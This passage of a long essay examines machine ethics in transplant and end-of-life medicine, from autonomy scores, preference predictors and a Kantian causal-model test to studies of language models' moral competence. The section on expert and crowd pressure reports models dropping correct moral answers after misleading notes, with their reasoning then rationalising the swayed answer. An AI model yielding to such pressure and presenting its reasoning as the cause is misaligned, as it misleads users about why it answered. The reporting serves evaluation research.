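People who understood illness chose the targets behind the failures of the American health program and the British liver score, so the programs' own lack of understanding is a poor explanation for those failures. The liver score's developers worked with liver specialists and, according to Narayanan and colleagues, put a lot of thought and care into it. They used a five-year limit because they had five years of data. In the American case, changing the target from costs to chronic conditions reduced the bias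 without giving the program any understanding of illness.

Understanding can help people notice that a target is wrong. The patient group that objected to the five-year limit in 2015 understood what dying at 30 would take from someone, and saw that the score left most of it out. A program that only calculates the score can't detect this omission, because the limit is part of the calculation. A doctor would also find the prediction that cancer helps people live longer absurd, but the program processed it like any other number.

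But people with plenty of understanding also missed these faults or failed to correct them. The fault in the cancer prediction was hard to see because it arose from two separate models, and researchers had to test the score on simulated patients to expose it. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old who needed a liver, asked the health service how her score worked, and staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She found out how it treated younger patients from a web calculator that a surgeon and his team had built.

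Choosing what to count as harm may depend more on understanding. A programmer could add a rule that counts prevented suffering when someone acts to spare the victim, and the program could then give the expected answer in both stories about Bob. But to write that rule, the programmer would have to see why sparing Bob from torture is different from robbing him before another thief does, and she could not learn that from the two causal models.

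## Representing choice, consent and individual claims

Suppose a program could forecast perfectly how well everyone would do after any decision. A woman with failing kidneys understands her options and has refused a transplant. The program predicts that she would live ten good years with a new kidney, so surgeons give her one while she is under anaesthetic for something else. She ends up better off, as predicted, but the surgeons have wronged her because the decision was hers to make.

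A full account of welfare can also leave out other things. If surgeons killed a healthy visitor and divided his organs among five patients, more people would survive, but the surgeons would have treated him as a supply of organs. When two patients have equally good reason to get the only kidney, choosing the one listed first in a file saves as many people as tossing a coin, but it gives the other patient no chance of getting it. The woman, the visitor and the patient listed later each have a *claim*, which is something owed to a particular person, as distinct from a reason to bring about a good result.

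### Autonomy as a number

In 2006 Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers when a patient refuses treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program uses three duties from a standard textbook of medical ethics: avoid harm (*non-maleficence*), do good (*beneficence*) and respect the patient's *autonomy*, her right to decide for herself. Someone rates each option on each duty with a whole number from −2 to +2, where −2 means a serious violation.

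These numbers don't settle what to do when the duties conflict. The developers gave the program cases where they thought ethicists knew the right answer, and it searched for a general rule that fitted them. According to Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, the resulting rule was that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and there is either any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

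Suppose a man on dialysis refuses a kidney because his cousin died after a transplant and he believes that nobody survives one. A nurse might judge that this false belief makes his decision less than fully autonomous, and that he would lose a great deal by refusing. Under the rule, she should then try again to change his mind. If he knows the odds and has had enough of hospitals, she would enter his decision as fully autonomous and would have no reason under the rule to challenge it, however many years he would lose. This is an advantage over a points table, in which a large enough benefit could outweigh his refusal.

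The Andersons used the same method for a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. In one case, a drug would make a patient slightly more comfortable if she took it at a set time, but she doesn't want to. The system can notify her supervisor or not. Hooker and Kim give these levels for the two options.

| Option | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
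| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

Notifying is better by 2 on beneficence and worse by 4 on autonomy. The Andersons rely on the judgment of two experts in medical ethics that the system shouldn't notify, and the program learns from that answer. People also decide how autonomous a refusal is and how severe a loss is, so they have made most of the moral judgments by the time they enter the numbers.

### Autonomy as freedom from interference

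Hooker and Kim argue that this treatment of autonomy works only because nobody but the patient stands to benefit. They imagine a company that lies in court to send an innocent manager to prison, which satisfies the press and raises the share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain 1 point of beneficence, the violation of the manager's autonomy has to count for −10,001 to rule out the lie. If there is only one shareholder, −2 is enough. The value of her autonomy would then depend on the number of shareholders, which is hard to justify.

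The objection assumes that the program would add up the levels. The learned rule about refusals isn't a sum, and a similar rule could forbid framing an innocent person whatever the benefit. But we couldn't expect the program to learn such a rule from cases about a single patient, so someone would have to supply cases like the manager's.

Hooker and Kim propose an alternative based on duties and reasons. They hold that people always act for reasons, so every action has the form "if these conditions hold, do this", which they call an *action plan*. One person's plan, $C_1(a) \Rightarrow A_1(a)$, interferes with another's, $C_2(b) \Rightarrow A_2(b)$, if $C_1(a)$ and $C_2(b)$ could hold at once and $A_1(a)$ would prevent $A_2(b)$. A plan violates another person's autonomy if whoever adopts it can't rationally deny that it interferes with that person's plan.

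For example, a woman intends to cross the road if no car is coming. A man who drags her back from an empty road violates her autonomy. He doesn't violate it if he drags her back because of a car she hasn't seen, since his plan applies only when a car is coming and hers only when none is.

The same scheme covers consent. Suppose a clinic reports missed doses to a supervisor, who then withdraws some of the patient's privileges. A patient who agreed to this on admission can't rationally plan to keep using those privileges after missing a dose, so reporting her doesn't interfere with her plans. A patient who never agreed could have such a plan, and reporting her would violate her autonomy. The number of people who would benefit makes no difference, because Hooker and Kim compare benefits only among actions that respect autonomy and pass a further test of whether everyone could act on the same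 reasons. The visitor presumably plans to go home after his appointment, so killing him is ruled out however many people his organs would save.

This deals with the manager's case, but it protects less than many patients would want. Hooker and Kim say that a preference is not an action plan. If reporting a missed dose doesn't affect what the patient can do, it doesn't violate her autonomy, even if she begged the staff to keep it private. They also hold that behaviour without a coherent rationale isn't action, so interfering with it can't violate autonomy. A frightened man who pulls his arm away from a needle and can't say why would have to rely on some other moral principle for protection.

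Hooker and Kim also leave the idea of interference unanalysed, and their scheme relies on a programmer to work out what people's plans are. Staff must make sure that a patient understood what she agreed to and had a realistic alternative. A box marked "consented" is only a proxy for this, since a donor whose family has threatened never to speak to him again may also tick it.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

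A patient in a coma can't consent. In many countries, a relative then has to decide as the patient would have, a standard called *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have chosen from the moral claim that others should act on the answer. It cites a review in which relatives and other surrogates got the factual question wrong about a third of the time.

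A statistical tool might do better. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* suggested in 2007 that a doctor could look up what similar patients want. She might learn, for instance, that 90% of people like her patient would want a breathing tube. Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal for a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey many people about their backgrounds, values and the treatments they would want in various situations, then use the patterns to predict the wishes of patients who could no longer speak for themselves.

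Critics replied that a decision about a patient should reflect her own values, not what is common among people of her age and religion. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed training a language model further on material from the individual patient, such as her emails and medical records.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested the first predictor built with machine learning, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It predicted whether a person would want to be resuscitated if her heart stopped. One version used only demographic facts, another added information likely to be in health records, and a third also used what people had said about their preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's own partners. The best was right 70.6%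 of the time, so it was still wrong about nearly three people in ten.

In May 2026, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, reported a test of how well GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, could predict patients' choices between two kidneys. The kidneys differed in how long the patient would wait, how long the kidney would work normally and how long it would work poorly. Guessing would have predicted half the choices correctly. GPT-4 predicted 75.5% correctly after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient, and 80.0% after seeing five. In a similar study of cancer treatments, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, it was right about 70% of the time.

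The patients in both studies were synthetic, with choices the researchers generated from statistical models of real people's answers. The results show that GPT-4 can infer preferences that follow a formula, which may be easier than predicting a real patient who changes her mind. But newer language models might do better.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, are encouraged by a study that interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulation of each. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues say that 85% accuracy in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the study's 85% is relative to people's own consistency, so if people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would have matched only about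 68%.

Making a predictor can also change the preferences it is supposed to predict. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), people trained an AI agent to speak for them in decisions about end-of-life care. Over five rounds, nine of the 15 participants revised at least one stated preference. According to Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, in about 12% of cases the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant came to agree with it. Choo, one of the researchers, warned against treating the 86.7% agreement between people and agents as a success, because some of it could come from people going along with the agent.

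### Does a correct prediction respect a choice?

Even a predictor that was never wrong might not respect a patient's autonomy. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, set out the argument in dispute as their critic Marco Annoni presents it:

1. Substituted judgment makes it possible to respect the autonomy of patients who can't decide.
2. Respecting their autonomy means choosing what they would choose.
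3. To do that, someone has to identify their treatment preferences.
4. A personalised predictor can identify those preferences.
5. Therefore, using the predictor makes it possible to respect their autonomy.

In *It is not about autonomy*, Annoni (2024) rejects the premises about respect but accepts the one about technology, at least for the sake of argument. He thinks respecting a person's autonomy involves more than giving her the right treatment. If acting on an unconscious patient's presumed values were enough to respect her autonomy, he argues, it would also be enough for a conscious patient. A doctor could then secretly give a patient a placebo and still respect her autonomy, as long as she would probably have agreed to it.

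Earp and colleagues reply that the secret placebo bypasses a choice the conscious patient can make for herself, whereas an unconscious patient has no current choice to bypass. They add that respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and that ordinary medicine relies on weaker forms of it. For instance, doctors follow advance directives even though these can't cover every situation. On their view, acting on the patient's former values respects her more than acting on other people's opinions about what is best for her.

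This is a good answer to the placebo example. It also explains what went wrong when the surgeons operated on the anaesthetised woman, since she had already made a choice and they could have waited to ask her again. But Annoni seems right that a prediction isn't a decision. If a patient wakes up and objects to what doctors did, they can show her a directive that she signed. With a predictor, they can say only that they had good reason to think she would have agreed. (Annoni doesn't oppose predictors. He thinks that they could be justified as a way of honouring a patient's identity or of easing the burden on relatives.)

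Another problem is what to predict. Earp and colleagues (2026) say the aim is to find treatments that fit a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen differently. If a morbid fear of needles made her refuse a drip, they think doctors shouldn't withhold drips for that reason once she is unconscious. Tests that compare predictions with people's stated choices don't measure whether a treatment fits those deeper values. This approach also depends on someone being able to tell a passing fear from a deep value, and the woman who refused a transplant might reasonably worry about who would make that judgment.

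### Kant's formula in a causal model

Predictors try to capture what a person wants, while Immanuel Kant's *formula of humanity* concerns the role she plays in someone else's plan. It requires us never to treat anyone merely as a means, but always also as an end. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) turns this requirement into a test that a computer can run.

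Their model lists the available actions, the background conditions, the possible consequences and the equations that link causes to effects. It also records the goals of each action, the people involved, and which actions and consequences affect each person for better or worse. For an action $a$, a person $p$, an action or consequence $v$ and a goal $g$, the test is:

$$\text{Means}(p) \iff \exists v\,\big[(a \leadsto v) \wedge (v \triangleright p) \wedge \exists g\,(v \leadsto g \wedge \text{Goal}(g))\big]$$

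$$\text{End}(p) \iff \exists g\,\big(\text{Goal}(g) \wedge g \triangleright_{+} p\big) \wedge \forall g\,\big(\text{Goal}(g) \rightarrow \neg(g \triangleright_{-} p)\big)$$

$$a \text{ is permissible} \iff \forall p\,\big(\text{Means}(p) \rightarrow \text{End}(p)\big)$$

The arrow $\leadsto$ means that one thing causes another: both happen, and the effect wouldn't have happened without the cause. The triangle $\triangleright$ means "affects", with a plus for better or a minus for worse. An action treats someone as a means if it affects her through something that helps to bring about its goal. It treats her as an end if at least one of its goals is good for her and none is bad for her. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

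The surgeon who kills the visitor fails this test. We can write the causal equations as

$$\text{removed} := \text{operate}, \qquad \text{dead} := \text{removed}, \qquad \text{survive}_i := \text{removed} \quad (i = 1, \dots, 5)$$

and make the survival of the five patients the surgeon's goal. Removing the organs is bad for the visitor, and the patients wouldn't survive without it, so he is a means. None of the surgeon's goals is good for him, so he isn't an end. The operation is therefore impermissible, and it would still be impermissible if there were fifty patients.

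Lindner and Bentzen's own example is the trolley problem, in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The one person's death does not help save the five, because they would live even if he survived. He is therefore not a means, and pulling the lever is permissible. Counting lives can't distinguish the two cases, since in both five people are saved and one dies. Lindner and Bentzen also define a stricter reading, on which anyone affected by a direct consequence of the action counts as a means, so pulling the lever is impermissible as well.

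The results depend heavily on what the modeller writes down. The surgeon needs the visitor's organs, but the visitor's death doesn't itself save anyone. If the model recorded that death is bad for him but left out that losing his organs is too, he would no longer count as a means on the less strict reading, and the test would permit the operation. It would also permit the operation if a colleague had been ready to remove the organs instead, because the outcome would no longer depend on the surgeon's action. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that their simple definition of a cause can't handle such back-up causes.

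The model has no term for consent, which matters a great deal for living donors. If a surgeon removes a woman's kidney to save her brother, and his survival is also good for her, she is both a means and an end, so the test permits the operation. It would also permit it if she had refused and the surgeon had drugged her. But if a man freely offers a kidney to a stranger, the test forbids the operation unless the model records the stranger's recovery as good for the donor, because losing the kidney is bad for him.

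Another of their examples raises a similar difficulty, though it involves no harm. Bob gives Alice flowers, but only because seeing Alice happy will make Celia happy. Everyone gains, so an account based on welfare would permit the gift, but the test forbids it unless Alice's happiness is also one of Bob's goals. By the same reasoning, a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings among her goals. Most people would think it enough that the driver agreed to take her. A programmer could add a variable for consent and a rule that uses it, but would then need an account of consent, which raises the problems about pressure and understanding again.

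*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) criticises the formalisation for relying on an informal and subjective notion of what affects people. The criticism is fair, because the model does not determine whether a stranger's recovery is good for a donor. But the model does represent why people act and whose loss brings about another person's gain, and a kidney-matching program records neither.

### The separateness of persons

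In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism doesn't take seriously the distinction between persons. Philosophers call this objection *the separateness of persons*. A woman may sensibly accept a painful operation this year to gain ten healthy years, because she will enjoy those years herself. Utilitarians reason the same way about a whole society, and accept a loss to one person if others gain more. But the visitor whom the surgeon kills gets nothing in return, because the benefit goes to five other people.

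Giving extra weight to harm doesn't remove the problem. If each life counts as 1, a program won't kill the visitor to save five patients as long as the extra weight on his death is more than 4. With ten patients, the weight has to be more than 9. For any fixed weight, enough patients would justify killing him.

A utilitarian could reply that ignoring the numbers doesn't respect separate persons either, since each of the five patients is a separate person with a life to lose. This reply has some force when nobody is being used, which is why most people would want an exchange to choose three transplants over two. It is less convincing in the visitor's case, because even if the patients have a claim to medical help, they have no claim to his organs.

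### Broome on fairness and lotteries

In his essay *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome distinguished claims from other reasons for giving someone a good, such as the benefit to society. Suppose a hospital could give its only kidney to a surgeon who would go on to save many lives. Saving those lives may be a reason to give her the kidney, but it doesn't mean the hospital owes it to her, and another patient who is just as ill has as strong a claim.

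Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Equal claims call for equal satisfaction, which is easy to arrange with money but impossible with one kidney and two patients. A lottery can at least give each patient an equal chance, which Broome regards as a kind of substitute for the kidney itself, though it is an imperfect one because one patient still goes without.

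Broome's account of fairness concerns how people fare relative to one another. Throwing the kidney away would treat both patients equally and so be perfectly fair, but it would obviously be wrong. Fairness is only one consideration, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. In one of his examples, one member of a group has to go on a mission that will probably be fatal, and one woman would do it better than the rest. Sending her might be best overall, but her talent doesn't weaken her claim to be spared, so she could complain that the others had no share in the risk.

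Lindner and Bentzen recommend choosing, among permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. When several are tied, the agent may choose "freely (or randomly)". For Broome, choosing freely and randomly are different when people have equal claims. In the three-pair graph from the kidney exchange, a solver that follows the order of the file chooses freely, but only a random choice gives the patient in pair 3 a chance.

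A sum of weights can't express this difference. Let $W_1$ be the total weight of the matching that includes pair 1, and $W_3$ the total for the one that includes pair 3. If the program chooses pair 1 with probability $p$, the expected total is

$$p\,W_1 + (1-p)\,W_3$$

When every transplant has a weight of 1, both totals are 2, so the expected total is 2 whatever $p$ is, and a fair coin scores the same as always choosing pair 1. If the programmer changes the weights so that one total is higher, the best value of $p$ is 1 or 0, and a coin toss scores worse than always choosing the option with the higher total. No weights make the coin toss score better than both of these fixed choices. The economist Peter Diamond made a similar objection in 1967 to theories that rank policies by expected total welfare.

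### Adding a constraint or a random draw

A programmer can reply that not everything has to go into the weights. To respect a donor's refusal, she can delete every arrow that starts from him. This rules out his donation however large the gain elsewhere, whereas a large enough gain could outweigh a weight of −1,000 on those arrows. To give two pairs equal chances, she can tell the program to maximise the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which makes $p$ one half. She could also add a tiny random number to each pair's weight before every run. The program would still maximise a sum, but each pair would win half the time.

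This reply refutes the view that a program can't respect claims unless it understands them. A donor who has refused keeps his kidney even if the program doesn't understand his refusal. But these additions depend on earlier judgments about who has a claim and how strong it is. A random draw is fair to the two patients only if their claims are equal. If a laboratory's mistake has already kept the patient in pair 3 from getting a kidney, the exchange may owe her more than an even chance.

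Under the American points system, a patient who has waited one day longer than an otherwise identical rival is certain to get the kidney. If waiting gives people a claim, one more day strengthens it only slightly, so on Broome's idea of proportion it seems fairer to give her only a slightly better chance. A program could easily run such a weighted lottery, but somebody would have to decide how much a day of waiting adds to a claim, and explain the result to patients who lost to someone who had waited less.

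## Whether language models grasp the moral reasons they give

Unlike the matching program, a language model could write that explanation. It can describe what a kidney does and what a week on dialysis is like, and explain why it seems unfair for one extra day of waiting to decide who gets the kidney. But a language model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people explain such things, so a good explanation might come from a grasp of the reasons or only from practice at producing text that resembles one.

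Hills's account of moral understanding doesn't easily distinguish a model that grasps moral reasons from one that only repeats them. Most of the abilities on her list involve giving reasons and judging similar cases, and a model may have read both the reasons and the cases before.

### Performance and competence

In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news service at co-author Joshua May's university, the paper's central distinction is between *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate answers, and *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

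Suppose a model recommends giving a kidney to a ten-year-old before an adult. If that is the right answer, the model has performed well. It is competent if it gave that answer because of a fact such as the child's growth, rather than because articles about transplants usually favour children. Researchers can try to tell which reason explains the answer by changing the case. A competent model should treat the patients more alike if the adult is 18 and still growing, but its answer should stay the same if the operation moves from Monday to Tuesday. The roadmap proposes running each question with many changes of both kinds, morally relevant and irrelevant.

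Such tests face several difficulties. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes Haas and colleagues' *facsimile problem*, in which a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. Models are trained on the standard moral dilemmas and commentary on them, so the roadmap recommends unfamiliar cases designed to elicit wrong answers. Models can also be brittle. In one experiment that the roadmap cites, they gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended, so researchers need to ask each question in several forms.

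Moral standards also vary between cultures, and no test, however well designed, can remove that difficulty. The British and American exchanges would choose different patients in the four-pair example, and a competent adviser might defend either choice.

May doesn't believe that current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. He also says that nobody yet has the tests to show such competence. The lack of tests is a good reason not to call a model a moral expert, but it also makes it hard to be sure that a model lacks competence.

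*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) says that existing evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgments. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into five abilities: identifying the relevant facts, deciding how much each one matters, saying what reason each one gives, reaching a coherent judgment, and recognising when information is missing. A model could be good at some of these and bad at others.

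### Nine models choose between kidney patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on the same choices that earlier researchers had given people. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have since replaced all nine and may choose differently.

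In one experiment, language models chose between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. Nine of the 14 questions varied only one of these facts, and the other five required trade-offs between them. Each model answered every question 60 times. Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they often disagreed with people about dependents. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but departed from people's choices when age and drinking differed too. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with *fewer* dependents. It is hard to see why having children should count against someone, though one could argue for ignoring dependents because a childless patient's life matters as much as a parent's.

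Another experiment used the eight patient profiles from Freedman and colleagues' survey. Every model agreed with the public about which two profiles should come first and which two last. Among the other four, people tended to give age more priority than drinking, and many models did the reverse. Some models decided by a single fact and used others only to break ties. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. They even chose a heavy drinker who had had cancer over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank, though the public ranked the older patient higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

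Dickerson and colleagues also tested models on comparisons from Boerstler and colleagues' work on whether people's answers change. When more than 90% of people chose the same patient, the models chose that patient too. On controversial comparisons, most models often chose the patient whom most people had not chosen. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to waiting time.

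These experiments test how models weigh one fact against another. The models weigh facts differently from the majority, but the majority may be wrong, and individual people often disagree with it too. In the first experiment, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6.2% of answers from the eight models compared. Dickerson and colleagues worry that such a uniform system would hide reasonable disagreement. That is a fair worry about using one model to advise everybody, but uniform answers are weak evidence about understanding, because a person with a settled view might also give the same answer 60 times.

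The models also rarely chose to toss a coin when that was an option, whereas people did so fairly evenly across the questions. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose the coin most often, did so much less than people. Dickerson and colleagues tried replacing the coin with other options, including "I need more information", but the models seldom chose those either. Failing to ask for information seems a more serious weakness than putting drinking before age, because an adviser who never asks will never hear about something like the mislabelled blood sample. Still, a model that doesn't pick this option from a list might ask a question in an ordinary conversation.

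### What fine-tuning changed

Dickerson and colleagues then *fine-tuned* four smaller models, that is, trained them further on a modest set of examples. The examples came from 132 people who had each made 40 choices between kidney patients. The models learned from everyone's first 30 choices and then predicted the last ten.

The best of them, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58.0% correct to 76.7%. When people could also choose to toss a coin, it improved from 45.2% to 65.8%. The researchers also trained a *decision tree*, a program that sorts cases with a series of simple questions, such as whether a patient is over a certain age. It got 77.6% right without the coin option and 64.4% with it. A decision tree has no understanding of what a kidney is, so predicting people's choices this well evidently doesn't require understanding their reasons.

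The fine-tuned models also learned to toss coins, but they did not learn what makes people undecided. More than 60% of their coin tosses came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

### Listing the considerations

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that researchers have underrated models' moral reasoning. They re-examined MoReBench, a test by Chiu and colleagues. For each moral dilemma in the test, philosophers listed criteria that a good analysis should meet. Models wrote analyses, and an automated judge checked them against these criteria. Even leading models met only about 60 to 75% of the criteria.

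Zhu and Lazar point out that the philosophers and the models had done different tasks. They gave the models the philosophers' task, which was to write a list of criteria, and checked how many of the philosophers' criteria appeared in the models' lists. The table shows the percentages for five of the seven models, with the criteria weighted by importance.

| Model | Covered in the model's list | Met by the model's analysis |
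|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models could evidently recognise many considerations that they left out of their analyses. Omitting a consideration is a less serious failure than not recognising it, since people also leave things out when they write a short essay about a dilemma.

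The models' lists also contained points that the philosophers had missed. Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only a philosopher had made. But 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides of a dilemma fairly. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more extra points than the models, 917 to 878.

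Zhu and Lazar also think that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% that broke the test's own rule about generality, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro check the changes. This raised the average score from 70.9% to 89.3%, but the tiny model Gemma 3 4B now scored 89.0%, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Perhaps a very small model can analyse these dilemmas as well as a large one, but the new criteria may be too easy to reveal a difference. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that we can't say whether the original scores were better or worse than a human's, because no philosophers wrote analyses for the same judge to mark.

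There is good evidence that models can identify relevant facts and say why they matter. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a test of eight models in which adding morally irrelevant details to a case changed how many moral features the models listed, but had little effect on what those features were.

A model's ability to produce a good list of moral considerations doesn't show that they determine its judgment. The surgeon who turned away a donor to protect the hospital's safety record could probably have listed every danger to the donor too.

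### The same verdict for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasons that people and models gave for their judgments. The study took 500 short cases from ETHICS, a widely used collection of moral questions. Three people and seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, judged each case. For three of the five kinds of case, the people and models also chose reasons from a list.

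The three leading models matched the human majority in 88 to 89% of cases, about as often as the people agreed with one another. The models' reasons differed more from people's. In one case, someone says that he doesn't have to pay at a toll booth because he stole the car. All the people and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all the cases about excuses, people most often classified the excuse as "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models classified it as "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

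Differences in reasons matter because they can lead to different verdicts in another case. Suppose the driver says that he doesn't have to pay because he *borrowed* the car. Someone who thought the theft was irrelevant will reject this excuse too, but someone who objected only to the theft has no reason to reject it. Asking the models about the borrowed car would be a better test of their reasons than asking them to choose from a list.

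But people also disagreed with one another about reasons. Machidon and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of reasons two judges shared by the number either had chosen. If one judge picks harm and disrespect and another picks harm and dishonesty, the overlap is one third. For everyday wrongs, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. For the moral principles behind excuses, the averages were 0.27 and 0.24. Failing to share a person's reasons therefore doesn't show that a model lacks understanding, since people often don't share each other's reasons either. The stronger finding is that the models differed from people in a consistent direction, although only five people took part, all from a similar Central European background.

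### Pressure from experts and crowds

Someone who understands why an answer is right should be able to keep it when others disagree but give no good reason to change. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested nine older models, the most capable of which was GPT-4o. They asked factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then asked them again with a note saying, without any argument, that experts or most people favoured one answer. Some notes supported the answer that the test counted as correct, and others supported the other answer.

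The researchers also tried telling the models to reason briefly before answering, or to judge independently of outside opinion. The table gives average results for the most strongly worded notes.

| Questions and instructions | Wrong answers corrected after a helpful note | Right answers abandoned after a misleading note |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| Moral, reasoning first | 51.0% | 50.7% |
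| Moral, judging independently | 17.2% | 16.3% |

Models were more likely to follow a correct note than an incorrect one on factual questions, but almost equally likely to follow either on moral questions. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad.

That conclusion is too strong. Before the models saw any notes, only 50.3% of their moral answers were correct, which is about chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the test's answers, it should follow helpful and misleading notes equally often, because both recommend the option it didn't choose. The low score may have more to do with the questions or their format than with the models' grasp of morality, since Machidon and colleagues' models did far better on cases from the same collection.

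It is more worrying that reasoning made GPT-4o easier to mislead. The model abandoned 13% of its correct moral answers after a misleading note, but 34% when it reasoned first. Kim and Flanigan examined 500 pieces of reasoning by models that had given in to the note. In factual cases, about a third of the models reached the correct answer in their reasoning but then gave the wrong one. In moral cases, the note usually affected the reasoning itself. One model argued that staying up late to help a boss was morally acceptable because people commonly accept it. A reader who saw only the reasoning might think it had led to the answer, when the note had influenced both.

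Kim and Flanigan didn't give people the same test. People also give in to experts and crowds, sometimes rightly. For example, a transplant coordinator has some reason to reconsider if she learns that every experienced colleague would choose the other patient, even before she hears their reasons.

### Facts that should change a judgment

A competent judge should respond to some changes in a case and ignore others. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added a feeling to descriptions of everyday actions. In one, a person buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, and feels either joy or remorse. Seven models rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 7.

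Positive feelings generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. The effect was largest for the small model Qwen 3 8B, whose average rating rose by 1.21 points with a positive feeling and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. On a set of questions about what people deserve, adding feelings reversed the ranking of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases. Human judges showed no such systematic shift. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted much less than the small models, which suggests that this weakness may shrink as models improve.

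Remorse was an exception, because the models judged an action more acceptable when the person regretted it. That may not be a mistake. Someone who regrets what she did seems better in one respect than someone who enjoyed it, even if the action itself was no better. A fact can be relevant to judging a person but not to judging her action.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, instead changed facts that often affect people's moral judgments. In each of their 302 dilemmas, someone could break a moral rule for a good purpose, such as by killing a gang leader to save hostages. Sauter and Schirmer then stressed the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering more vividly, or turned strangers into close relatives. They tested 22 models, from small open ones to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

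Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people surveyed about 20 of the dilemmas did too, so this shift alone doesn't distinguish models from humans. Turning strangers into relatives moved people most, by 12 points, compared with 8 for stressing the benefits, but most models responded more to the benefits. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily respond as they did when the facts changed, which supports the roadmap's case for varying each question.

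Being more sensitive to family ties doesn't always improve a model's moral judgments. We might think less of a man who wouldn't break a minor law to save his daughter, but a transplant coordinator who moved her own brother up the list would be doing something wrong. To judge both cases well, a model would have to account for the coordinator's duty to treat patients impartially.

### Moral concepts inside the models

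Researchers can also look inside a model for something that corresponds to the reasons it gives. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families for five kinds of moral concern that some psychologists regard as basic: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

When a model reads a sentence, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. To find a direction for care, Yu and colleagues averaged the activations for scenarios about care and subtracted the average for other scenarios:

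$$v = \bar h_{\text{care}} - \bar h_{\text{other}}$$

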